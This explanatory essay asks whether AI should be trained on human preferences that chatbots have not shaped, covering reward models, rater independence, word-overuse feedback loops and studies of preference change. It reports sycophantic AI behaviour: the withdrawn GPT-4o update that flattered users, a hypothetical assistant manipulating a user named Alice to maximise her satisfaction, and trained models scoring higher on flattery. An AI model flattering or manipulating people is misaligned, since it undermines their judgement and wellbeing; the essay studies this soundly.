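# Should AI be trained on human preferences that AI has not influenced?

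## How people's judgements train AI, and how AI reaches those people

AI developers train their systems partly on people's judgements. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same question, or presses a thumbs-up button under a reply, and the developer uses many such judgements to adjust the system towards what people like. Much of the way chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude talk comes from this kind of training.

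The method takes people's preferences as given. That was a harmless simplification when few people had talked to a chatbot. Hundreds of millions now do, and they may have come to like some qualities in an answer through using earlier chatbots. A developer that trains on their judgements could be training on the effects of its own products. Should AI learn from what people want now, from what they wanted before AI influenced them, or from what they would want if AI had never influenced them?

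### From comparisons to a trained system

A language model is first trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. At that stage it can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next two steps. Developers train the model further on good answers written by people or existing models. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

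Human feedback, meaning people's ratings, comparisons or corrections of AI outputs, is one source of reward signals. People cannot read every response that a model writes during training, so developers build a substitute for them. They collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives every response a score r. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

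P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. If their scores differ by 1, the predicted chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring response is 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices that people made. The reward model can then score responses that no person has seen. Reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons.

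Slight preferences can matter a good deal. Suppose people choose answers with some feature 52 times in 100, other things being equal. By the formula, that feature is worth about 0.08 points, which is very little in any single comparison. But the main model can gain those points in every answer it writes by including the feature.

### What developers collect in 2026

Paid raters still do some of the judging. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, by Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes reward models that learned from millions of human judgements.

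What AI learns from people's judgements depends partly on whose judgements they are. Sodhi and colleagues searched for written marking schemes that reproduced the choices of two reward models, one for a population resembling ChatGPT's ordinary users and one for experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The scheme for ordinary users rewarded confident answers that accepted the user's premise and gave something concrete, even with minor inaccuracies. The experts' scheme put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions exactly. The two groups had also seen different prompts and answers, so their tastes explain only part of the difference between the schemes.

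Users also supply feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI added this feedback as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. The users who tried the new version before launch liked it, but it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of release. The company concluded that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

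Public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena gather votes in the same side-by-side form, mainly to rank models. A developer could train on these votes, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing so in its account of its reward signals, and neither does Anthropic in its description of its crowd work.

The remaining kind of feedback comes from AI judges that apply written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution", a long description of the values it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the document to rank possible responses, and those rankings can help train later versions. This reduces the need for human raters, though people still write the principles. Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude for input on the text, so this method does not guarantee independence from AI.

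### The target and the data

Ratings are data from which developers estimate the training target, which is what they intend the system to satisfy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction between intended behaviour in general and the methods used to train it. The Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should act, describes the behaviour without specifying the training methods.

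A reward model's scores can differ from what people want even when nobody's preferences have changed. Sodhi and colleagues examined a reward model trained on people's comparisons of how web pages looked, and found that it scored an attractive page with broken buttons above a plainer one, though people presumably want buttons that work.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found something similar in a larger study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Ratings correlated with features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, at least as strongly as with textual measures of the qualities it had asked about. But people who cared more about a quality tended to favour models that other participants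 saw as strong on it, and people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. Still, a developer who treats ratings as a direct statement of what people want will get some of it wrong.

Better measurement can fix that sort of error, but it can't help when AI has changed what a person wants and their rating accurately records the change. The rest of the discussion is about this second problem, and it uses the following terms. A *preference* is a person's tendency to rank or choose one thing above another. *Influence* is any effect that a system has on a person's preferences, welcome or not. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's capacity to weigh reasons, for instance by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. An *AI-shaped preference* is one that a person would not hold, or would hold less strongly, had AI not affected them. The term doesn't imply that the preference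 is good or bad, since someone who comes to love chess after a chatbot explains the rules also has an AI-shaped preference.

### Words that go round the cycle

If later models are then trained on these changed preferences, the result is a *feedback loop*. Vocabulary is an everyday example. Chatbots became notorious for overusing words such as "delve", "intricate" and "meticulous", and researchers have studied most stages of the path from raters to models to ordinary speech.

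Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of a small Llama model from Meta, one from before the training stage that includes human feedback and one from after it. Both versions completed 9,853 half-finished medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used the adjective "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the earlier one. To test whether people like the words that the later version used more often, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries of the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters. They showed the participants pairs of abstracts that matched in length and, as far as possible, in content, but one abstract in each pair had more of these words. After careless participants were excluded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of these words.

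So people who resemble raters do slightly prefer these words. Real raters' preference plausibly caused the overuse, but this is an inference. Meta's two models differ in other ways besides human feedback, and developers keep most of their feedback data private. Juzek and Ward also excluded texts containing the 21 most notorious words, including "delve", because the public had already turned against those words. They ran the experiment roughly two years after ChatGPT's release, so participants may have acquired some of their preference from chatbots. However, nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived.

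There is stronger evidence for the next stage, in which models influence people. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes, because written sentences may have been pasted from a chatbot. A later revision extends the data to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the study estimates how often speakers would have used it without ChatGPT, by combining other words whose use had followed the same trend before the release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose. The effect was much weaker across podcasts in general, and sports podcasts showed no rise in "delve".

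Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in science and technology podcasts totalling 22 million words. Of the 20 words they tracked, 14 became more frequent, but only five of those increases were statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. They leave open whether AI caused the shift or the language was already moving that way.

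An experiment by Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot causes people to adopt its words. In the experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly stuck to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Because the words were assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The experiment ended after that one session, so it is unknown how long the habit lasts.

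Nobody has yet shown the last stage, in which people who picked up a word from a chatbot give higher ratings to answers that use it, and so train the next model to use it. The nearest evidence comes from the end of the same experiment, where participants chose the better of two labels for an object and picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. This resembles a rater's choice between two answers, but naming a mug is very different from judging an answer, and no developer trained a model on the results.

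AI can also lead people to avoid its habits. After mid-2024, once "delve" had become a well-known sign of machine writing, its use in science and technology podcasts fell to about 15% below the estimated level without ChatGPT, and OpenAI's later models used it much less. A speaker who avoids "delve" because it sounds like a chatbot has a preference shaped by AI, and so does one who adopted the word in 2023. Anyone who wants training data free of AI influence has to deal with both kinds of preference.

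### Alice and her assistant

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrules what she wants now. If it complies, it defeats the purpose of her original request, which she made for situations like this.

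In a second version of the story, the assistant helps cause the change. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than urging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her as she eats badly. Alice ends up content and endorses what the assistant did. But at the time of her first request, she would have been horrified by it and might have called it manipulation.

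The data in this second version are accurate. If Alice gives the assistant a thumbs-up, she means it, and a reward model that predicts her approval is correct. Any problem would lie in the choice of target, for which there are three candidates.

*Current preferences* are what Alice wants at the time the developer collects feedback, whatever caused her to want it. In both versions, she prefers the fast food at that time.

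The *earlier baseline* is the set of preferences she actually had at some date before the AI influence in question. If that date is when she made her first request, the assistant should refuse, again in both versions.

The *counterfactual baseline* consists of the preferences Alice would have now if the AI influence had not occurred. No one can observe these preferences directly. In the first version, nothing suggests that the assistant changed her mind, so she would presumably want the fast food anyway. In the second, she might still be worried about her health if the assistant had not soothed her, or she might have relaxed anyway after a good test result or a talk with a friend.

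Carroll and colleagues ask which preferences should have authority when the people who hold them are open to undue influence from AI. For a developer deciding what to train on, the question is which of these three targets, if any, AI should follow.

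## What "independent of AI influence" can mean

A developer who asks for ratings that are independent of AI influence could have any of five conditions in mind:

- *Unaided rating.* No AI system helps the rater while they compare the answers.
- *Separation from the trained model.* The model that will learn from the ratings has had no effect on the rater's preferences.
- *No exposure.* No AI system has ever affected the rater's preferences, either directly or through other people.
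- *Counterfactual match.* The rater gives the answer that they would have given in a world without AI.
- *Uncorrelated errors.* If one rater is wrong about a comparison, that does not make another rater more likely to be wrong about it too.

A rater can meet one of these conditions and fail another. None of them concerns whether the influence was fair. Someone who came to like short answers after a chatbot made a good case for them may fail several conditions and still have procedural independence, meaning no one manipulated or coerced them into the preference.

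### A rater who uses chatbots every day

Ben, an imaginary rater, has used chatbots every day for three years, mostly to write emails and plan meals. A developer shows him two answers to a question about getting a landlord to repair a boiler. Answer A opens with a line of sympathy and gives the advice as a list, while Answer B gives the same advice in one plain paragraph. Ben picks A, though three years ago he would have found sympathy from a machine a little creepy.

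If Ben read both answers and made up his own mind, his rating was unaided. This is a weak requirement because it covers only the few minutes he spends on the task, and he brings three years of habit to them. But it does exclude a rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot, copies its verdict, and sells that to the developer as his own preference.

Whether Ben is separate from the trained model depends on what counts as the model. If it means the exact version now in training, he probably is, because the developer has not released it. If it means the whole product line, he is not separate if he has spent his three years with earlier versions, because he learned to like their style and the new version will have inherited much of it. Even under the narrower definition, he can lose his separation if the developer keeps updating the model and sending him its new answers. In the picture-guessing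 game that Yakura and colleagues ran, one short session was enough to change which words people used. People who press thumbs-up buttons are rating a product they already use, so their feedback offers hardly any separation.

Ben plainly fails the no-exposure condition, and nothing the developer does now can change that. The condition is also less clear than it looks. Search engines and video recommendations use AI, so a strict reading would cover influence from well before ChatGPT. Even people with no exposure to AI would have preferences shaped by other things. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of psychology and social science to argue that people form preferences through the tools they use, the media they follow and the times they grow up in. Without AI, Ben's taste in emails would have come from his school, his boss and his phone. There is still a reason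 to single out AI, because developers retrain it every few months on preferences it has influenced, which doesn't happen with a school.

Nobody can directly observe whether Ben's choice is a counterfactual match. Suppose his employer adopted a friendlier house style for emails in the same year, and this alone would have given him the same taste, just as strongly. Then he would pick A with or without AI. He fails the no-exposure condition because chatbots influenced him, but his preference is not AI-shaped. The definition is also awkward because no one in a world without AI would ask Ben to choose between two chatbot answers. One has to imagine him meeting chatbots for the first time today, and people's first reactions to a new technology may be a poor guide to what they want from it.

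### Counting raters who share their errors

Whether errors are uncorrelated depends on all the raters together, so Ben can't pass or fail alone. Suppose that n raters score the same answer, and write each score as

score = target value + s + e

where s is an unknown shift that all the raters share and e is an error particular to one rater. As the developer averages over more raters, the personal errors cancel out, but s stays as large as it was. The correlation ρ between two raters' errors is the fraction of the error variance that comes from s. If σ² is the variance of one rater's error, the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With independent errors it would be just σ²/n. So n raters with correlated errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

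effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same variance for people's comparisons of AI answers.

With 1,000 raters and a correlation of ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. Hiring 10,000 raters would still give about 20, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

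Much smaller correlations matter when a developer is looking for small differences. Lee considers two models, one of which people prefer 55% of the time. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, a developer needs about 1,051 independent judgements. At a correlation of 0.0001, that rises to 1,174. At 0.001, no number of judgements is enough, since the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000.

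Lee found almost no correlation between Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt, but voters there rarely share a prompt, so there was little to compare. The comparison could also miss an influence shared by all voters. If chatbots had made every voter a little fonder of lists, lists would win more often on all prompts. That would look like, and might well be, genuine evidence that people like lists.

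People shared errors before chatbots, too, because some sentences confuse many readers. Kohli used a dataset from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, in which 100 people had labelled each item, for instance by saying whether one sentence followed from another. If a label counts as an error whenever it differs from the majority's, ten people's labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. By the formula, that is a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors.

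AI judges share more of their mistakes. Kohli gave the same items to nine models from seven developers and found them worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed on an item in the main dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time; independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available models that chose between pairs of answers. They amounted to 3.5 independent judges, even when they were unanimous, and neither model family nor prompt style explained their shared errors. Unaided rating therefore matters more than it seemed to in Ben's case, because a thousand raters who quietly let chatbots choose for them could provide only a handful of independent opinions.

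### The same ratings, two targets

The calculation took it for granted that s is an error. Whether it is one depends on the training target.

Suppose chatbots have made all 1,000 raters fonder of Answer A's style. If the developer wants to know what people prefer now, this fondness is part of the target value, so s is zero. Only personal errors remain, such as slips of attention, and the 1,000 ratings count as 1,000 independent ratings. If the developer wants to know what people would have preferred without AI, the fondness is an error that all the raters share, and their ratings may count as 20 independent ones.

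No statistic computed from the ratings can show which of these figures is the right one, so a correlation between raters can't serve as evidence that AI influence has spoiled the data. The developer first has to choose a target on other grounds.

That is easy for some questions, such as whether a program runs or a date is right, because the answers do not depend on anyone's taste. If chatbots have taught many people the same false date, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and hardly anyone would want a model to learn the mistake.

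### Opinions with causes in common

The belief that independent opinions carry special weight has a mathematical source. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, argued that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right increases toward certainty as the jury grows.

In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann ask what sort of independence jurors could have. Two jurors who never speak to each other can still have correlated opinions, because the same things influenced both. In their example, jurors think better of the defendant on sunny days, so one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the day was sunny, and therefore that the next juror will also vote to acquit. One can reasonably expect only a weaker kind of independence, in which opinions that do not cause one another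 are independent *given their common causes*. Once you know the weather, the evidence and everything else that reached both jurors, knowing one juror's vote does not help you predict the other's.

Raters' opinions have always had common causes, so they were never fully independent, even before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, language and concepts among these causes. Chatbots add another, perhaps an unusually uniform one, because hundreds of millions of people use the same few products.

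Knowing what influenced all the raters does not remove the influence. If we take it as given that the raters have all used similar chatbots, their choices behave like tosses of the same biased coin. More tosses give a better estimate of the bias but do not reduce it. Dietrich and Spiekermann's companion paper, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), drops Condorcet's independence assumption and proves that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. A developer should expect about the same from a bigger pool of raters.

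This reasoning runs into a problem once AI learns from the raters, because earlier raters can then influence later ones. Opinions can be independent given their common causes only if none is a cause of another. Raters who work separately meet this condition within one round of training. But suppose that Ben's choice of Answer A helps to train a chatbot, and its style then wins over Carla, who rates the next version. Ben's opinion is now among the causes of Carla's, though the two have never met.

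Jury theorems also need a correct answer that the jurors' own opinions do not determine. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore rule out self-fulfilling predictions, such as a bank run that happens because enough people expect it. A defendant's guilt does not depend on what the jurors think, but "Which answer do people prefer?" is uncomfortably close to a self-fulfilling prediction, because raters who report that people like sympathy may help to create a product that teaches people to like it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also more controversial whether attitudes other than beliefs can be correct at all.

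### When nearly everyone uses AI

A developer could find out how chatbots have affected Ben by comparing him with people just like him who have never encountered AI, but such people are becoming hard to find.

People who still don't use chatbots are not a random sample. They may be older than Ben, or have jobs that involve little writing. Some tried a chatbot, hated the way it talked and never went back. Suppose that a panel of non-users prefers the plain paragraph about the boiler. That could be because chatbots have changed everyone else's taste, or because people who like plain paragraphs avoid chatbots. In the second case, the developer has selected the panel for the preference it hoped to measure.

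People who don't use chatbots still read AI-written text in emails from colleagues and on web pages. They also hear people who have picked up its habits, such as the increased use of "delve" on science podcasts. This indirect exposure makes non-users more like users, so comparing the two groups will tend to understate AI's influence. Other differences between people who use chatbots and people who avoid them may make the comparison overstate it. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

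Random assignment solves part of the problem. A researcher could pay randomly chosen users to give up chatbots for a month, then have them rate answers alongside people who had carried on as usual. The two groups would have been alike on average at the start. However, those who gave up chatbots would keep many of their existing habits and still live among colleagues and web pages that AI had influenced. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of one more month of use, which is worth knowing but is much smaller than the total effect of AI.

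Old data avoid all this, because ChatGPT could not have shaped anyone's tastes in 2019. But they don't include preferences about newer questions. People in 2019 could not say how often a coding agent should stop to ask permission, or how much an assistant should remember about their private lives, because they had never dealt with such things. The older the data are, the more the world has also changed in ways unrelated to AI.

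Some of the five conditions are easier to apply than others when AI use is widespread. Developers can still require unaided rating and partly enforce it, though enforcement gets harder as browsers and word processors come with built-in assistants. Separation from the trained model is workable if the developer names a product and a period, because raters can answer a question like "Have you used this chatbot in the past six months?" The no-exposure condition is close to useless for screening living raters and remains useful only for describing old data.

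Researchers can test for a counterfactual match when they can withhold one influence from randomly chosen people, as Yakura and colleagues did with single words. For AI as a whole, the test would require a formal comparison with a world without AI, which nobody can observe. Whether raters' errors are uncorrelated is worth measuring wherever there is an agreed right answer, especially when many raters rely on the same few chatbots.

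### Ratings depend on how developers collect them

Even if a developer found raters whom AI had never influenced, their ratings would still depend on how the developer asked for them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference at the moment they are asked about it. In one classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the figures were equivalent.

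Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people from the crowdwork site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants reported only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 people reported none. One person chose a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", though it described Lucifer as a planet.

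Chatbots are unlikely to be the main explanation, because psychologists reported this effect, called choice blindness, in 2005. In their experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps.

The 91% figure overstates how oblivious raters were. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the reasons people wrote still fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they evidently remembered something of it. In 21% the reasons fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% they were too vague to tell. Nine people who had never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it at the time but been too polite, or too keen to finish, to say so.

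The design has other limits. The explanation page showed only one answer, whereas professional rating sites often keep both in view. Crowdworkers may behave differently from professional raters. AI models did most of the sorting of people's explanations, although Wu reports a manual check of which answer each one fitted. More important for training, developers record the choice itself, which participants made before any swap. The experiment therefore shows that people will often defend the opposite choice if told it was theirs, but not that recorded choices are wrong.

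Wu took the pairs from a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, before ChatGPT. The new participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the dataset's own researchers had agreed with its raters only 63% of the time, and different pairs or different people could easily explain the seven-point gap. Because agreement was already so low when the dataset was made, comparing new ratings with the old ones is a poor way to measure whether four years of AI influence have changed people's preferences.

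A developer might not notice if its way of collecting ratings had distorted them. Wu swapped some of the labels in the same dataset and trained small reward models on the result. Swapping a random 10% of labels lowered a model's accuracy on untouched comparisons by less than one percentage point. Swaps did more harm on close calls. Swapping 30% of labels at random changed about 20% of one model's verdicts, while swapping the closest 30% changed 40%. A question's wording or a page's layout presumably also sways people most on close calls.

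AI judges' preferences also depend on how one asks. After each model chose between two answers, Wu told it that the one it had rejected was much better and that it should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model switched 91% of the time.

### Training the raters

Some researchers want to make use of this dependence. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons has to assume a rule that links what people value to what they choose, and researchers usually look for a rule that fits how people already choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to get raters to choose in the way the rule assumes.

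Their participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. Under one rule, people prefer the route that has earned more points so far, while under another they prefer the route that shows better decisions, even if it has earned fewer. The two rules can conflict, just as buying a winning lottery ticket leaves someone better off even though it was a bad decision.

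The researchers tried three methods. They showed some participants each route's score under one of the rules, without telling them to use it, and this moved choices towards that rule in groups of about 40. Teaching participants to work out the score themselves had the same effect in groups of ten, but only the training in counting points carried over to a different game. Changing the question had less effect. When the researchers asked nine people which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path they preferred, choices moved modestly but significantly towards counting points. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one rule moved choices significantly towards another.

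The purpose of the exercise was for an algorithm to work out the game's true points from people's choices. This was usually easier when the choices followed the rule, but the algorithm did worse with choices from the people who had learned to count points.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aimed to change only how people expressed their preferences. In their game, the preferences themselves could hardly have changed, because the researchers had told participants what each coin and each move was worth, which left no private opinion about coins for the training to alter. Outside the game, too, what people express clearly can change while what they want stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were teaching a machine sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil the norms they thought it should have.

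Ratings of chatbot answers are harder to interpret, because Ben has no table showing how many points sympathy is worth. If a developer trains him for weeks to reward short answers, he might follow the instructions at work and still enjoy long answers at home, or he might come to like short ones. Acting out a preference can sometimes be enough to produce it. Wu cites earlier choice-blindness experiments in which the swaps had lasting effects. The false choice carried over into people's later choices between faces, and in a study of political attitudes, their voting intentions shifted.

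Researchers could test whether a developer's instructions change raters' own taste by asking trained raters, some weeks later and away from the job, which answers they would rather get themselves. If their taste had moved towards the instructions, the developer would have created part of the preference it was trying to measure, without using an AI system to do it.

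## How far AI has been shown to change what people prefer

If people's preferences never changed, current preferences, the earlier baseline and the counterfactual baseline would all be the same. If preferences changed but AI had no effect on them, only the earlier baseline would differ. How much the choice between the three matters therefore depends on how much preferences have changed and how much of that change AI caused. Researchers can measure the total change by returning to the same people, but to measure AI's share they need a comparison group that used less AI or a different kind.

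### People change their answers anyway

Some changes in preference mean very little. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each description listed eight features of the patient, such as their number of children, years on the waiting list and any violent crimes. People took part in up to five sessions within two weeks and judged 60 pairs in each. Six pairs came up twice in every session, so anyone who finished all five judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the layout each time to stop people from recognising the repeats.

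The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

Random variation in people's answers can look like an effect of AI. Suppose someone answering a question with two options departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time. Two of their answers to that question will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A researcher who questioned many such people before and after a month of chatbot use would see nearly a third of them change their answer, even if the chatbot had no effect. A shift in the group's average is better evidence of a real change, because random variation doesn't move a whole group in one direction.

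Not all of the variation was random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models matched slightly less closely when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely on fewer features. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about, and Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone cannot show which. The researchers also trained small neural networks to predict each person's choices. For people whose answers and apparent reasoning both varied a lot, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest people, and it tended to grow as the training data aged. For some people, a record of their preferences can therefore start to go out of date within two weeks. However, the participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and most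 who started the study did not complete three sessions.

### What people said they wanted in 2023

Two years is a more useful interval for studying the effects of AI. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how an AI system should behave, then rated answers from 21 models. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of them about 22 months later for *PRISM-X*. By then, the share of this group who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. If using AI greatly changes what people want from it, one might expect to see that change in this group.

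The researchers showed each of the 530 people the statement they had written in 2023, and 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. The researchers then invited them to edit the statement until it reflected what they wanted now, and 248 people made changes. Only 42 people had not agreed with their old statement, so at least 206 edited a statement they had just endorsed. Most of the edits were small (121 characters on average), and some only tidied up the wording.

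The 92% figure is weak evidence that preferences stayed the same. People only had to read a text they knew was their own and decide whether they objected to it, rather than work out again what they wanted. Many of the statements were requests for things that hardly anyone would object to, such as honesty or a lack of bias. A person could endorse the same words in both years and still have changed their mind about how friendly an answer should be. People also like to appear consistent, and participants in the choice-blindness experiments often defended choices they had never made.

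The editing task has a similar weakness, because anyone who didn't bother to edit their statement counts as unchanged. Having people write a new statement before they saw the old one would have been more informative. The researchers sorted the topics in the statements into 20 groups and found a significant increase in only one. The share of people who wanted guidance tailored to them rose from 42% to 50%. AI may have caused this, but there was no comparison group of people who hadn't used it.

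### Old ratings, new conversations

The ratings from 2023 provide a better test, because Kirk and colleagues could check whether those ratings still predicted what people liked. They trained two versions of a small Llama model on the old ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, while the other also learned from each individual's own. In 2025, participants talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original Llama and to a Llama model whose instructions described the participant.

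When participants compared the four models' opening answers, they chose the individually trained version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0%, and the model with the description 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the two trained versions 5.8 and 4.3 points above the original on a 100-point scale.

So people's ratings still gave some information about their tastes almost two years later. It is harder to tell how much those tastes had changed, because the researchers did not train a model on new ratings from 2025 for comparison. Each person's own ratings from 2023 added only about 1.5 points to what the model could learn from the whole group. Perhaps shared tastes last longer than personal ones, or perhaps each person gave too few ratings for the model to learn much from. Even within a single sitting in 2025, the model that someone rated highest was also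 the one they ranked first only 69% of the time.

The length of the answers explains part of the result. The trained versions' opening answers were about 71 characters longer than those of the other models, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose an answer. When the researchers controlled for length, the individually trained version kept a significant advantage over the original, but the pooled version lost much of its advantage.

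Training also amplified other traits. An AI judge scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the trained versions scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting more like a friend than a tool), and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers. They were also slightly less opinionated. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of the first three traits, even after the researchers allowed for length. One extra point for specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

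People were therefore rewarding some flattery in 2023 and still rewarding it in 2025. This shows how preferences shape models. To find out whether models with these traits then change people's preferences, researchers have to choose which model each person talks to.

### Choosing whom to confide in

The clearest changes so far are in how willing people are to confide in AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, recruited 1,951 people for three experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. In two of the experiments, they then discussed it in a five-minute text chat. The researchers assigned chat partners largely at random, regardless of participants' preferences, and told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human.

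Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Among people who had originally wanted a human, those who got an AI were also more likely to say they would choose an AI next time than those who got a human.

Five minutes with a chatbot seems to have done little to increase support for AI. In the group that talked to an AI, 358 of 529 people (68%) had wanted an AI partner at the start, and support for AI then rose by about 2 points. In the group that talked to a person, 258 of 415 (62%) had wanted an AI, and support then fell by about 17 points. Most of the final gap between the groups comes from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. One likely reason is that they found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected.

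The experiment shows that a short conversation can change what people say they want. It cannot show how either group differed from people who had no conversation, because it didn't include any. Participants also answered immediately after the chat. The researchers had to exclude more people from the human group because of dropped connections and technical faults, but including those who had managed to chat made little difference to the results.

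Shi and colleagues also ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both.

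| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

What people talked about with ChatGPT seems to explain why two of the groups moved towards AI and the third did not. All three groups used ChatGPT and answered the same questions twice, so the passing of a month and the repeated survey don't explain the difference. Willingness to choose AI rose significantly more in the other two groups than in the non-personal group, but willingness to choose a human fell significantly more only in the personal group. Even in the personal group, far more people would still choose a human than an AI.

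Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the study were included in the analysis, mostly because others missed tasks or surveys, and people who disliked talking to ChatGPT may have been more likely to give up. The groups also differed more than is ideal at the start, although the analysis adjusted for this. The study had no group that avoided AI altogether, so it cannot measure the total effect of using ChatGPT. The researchers also did not check whom people actually turned to afterwards.

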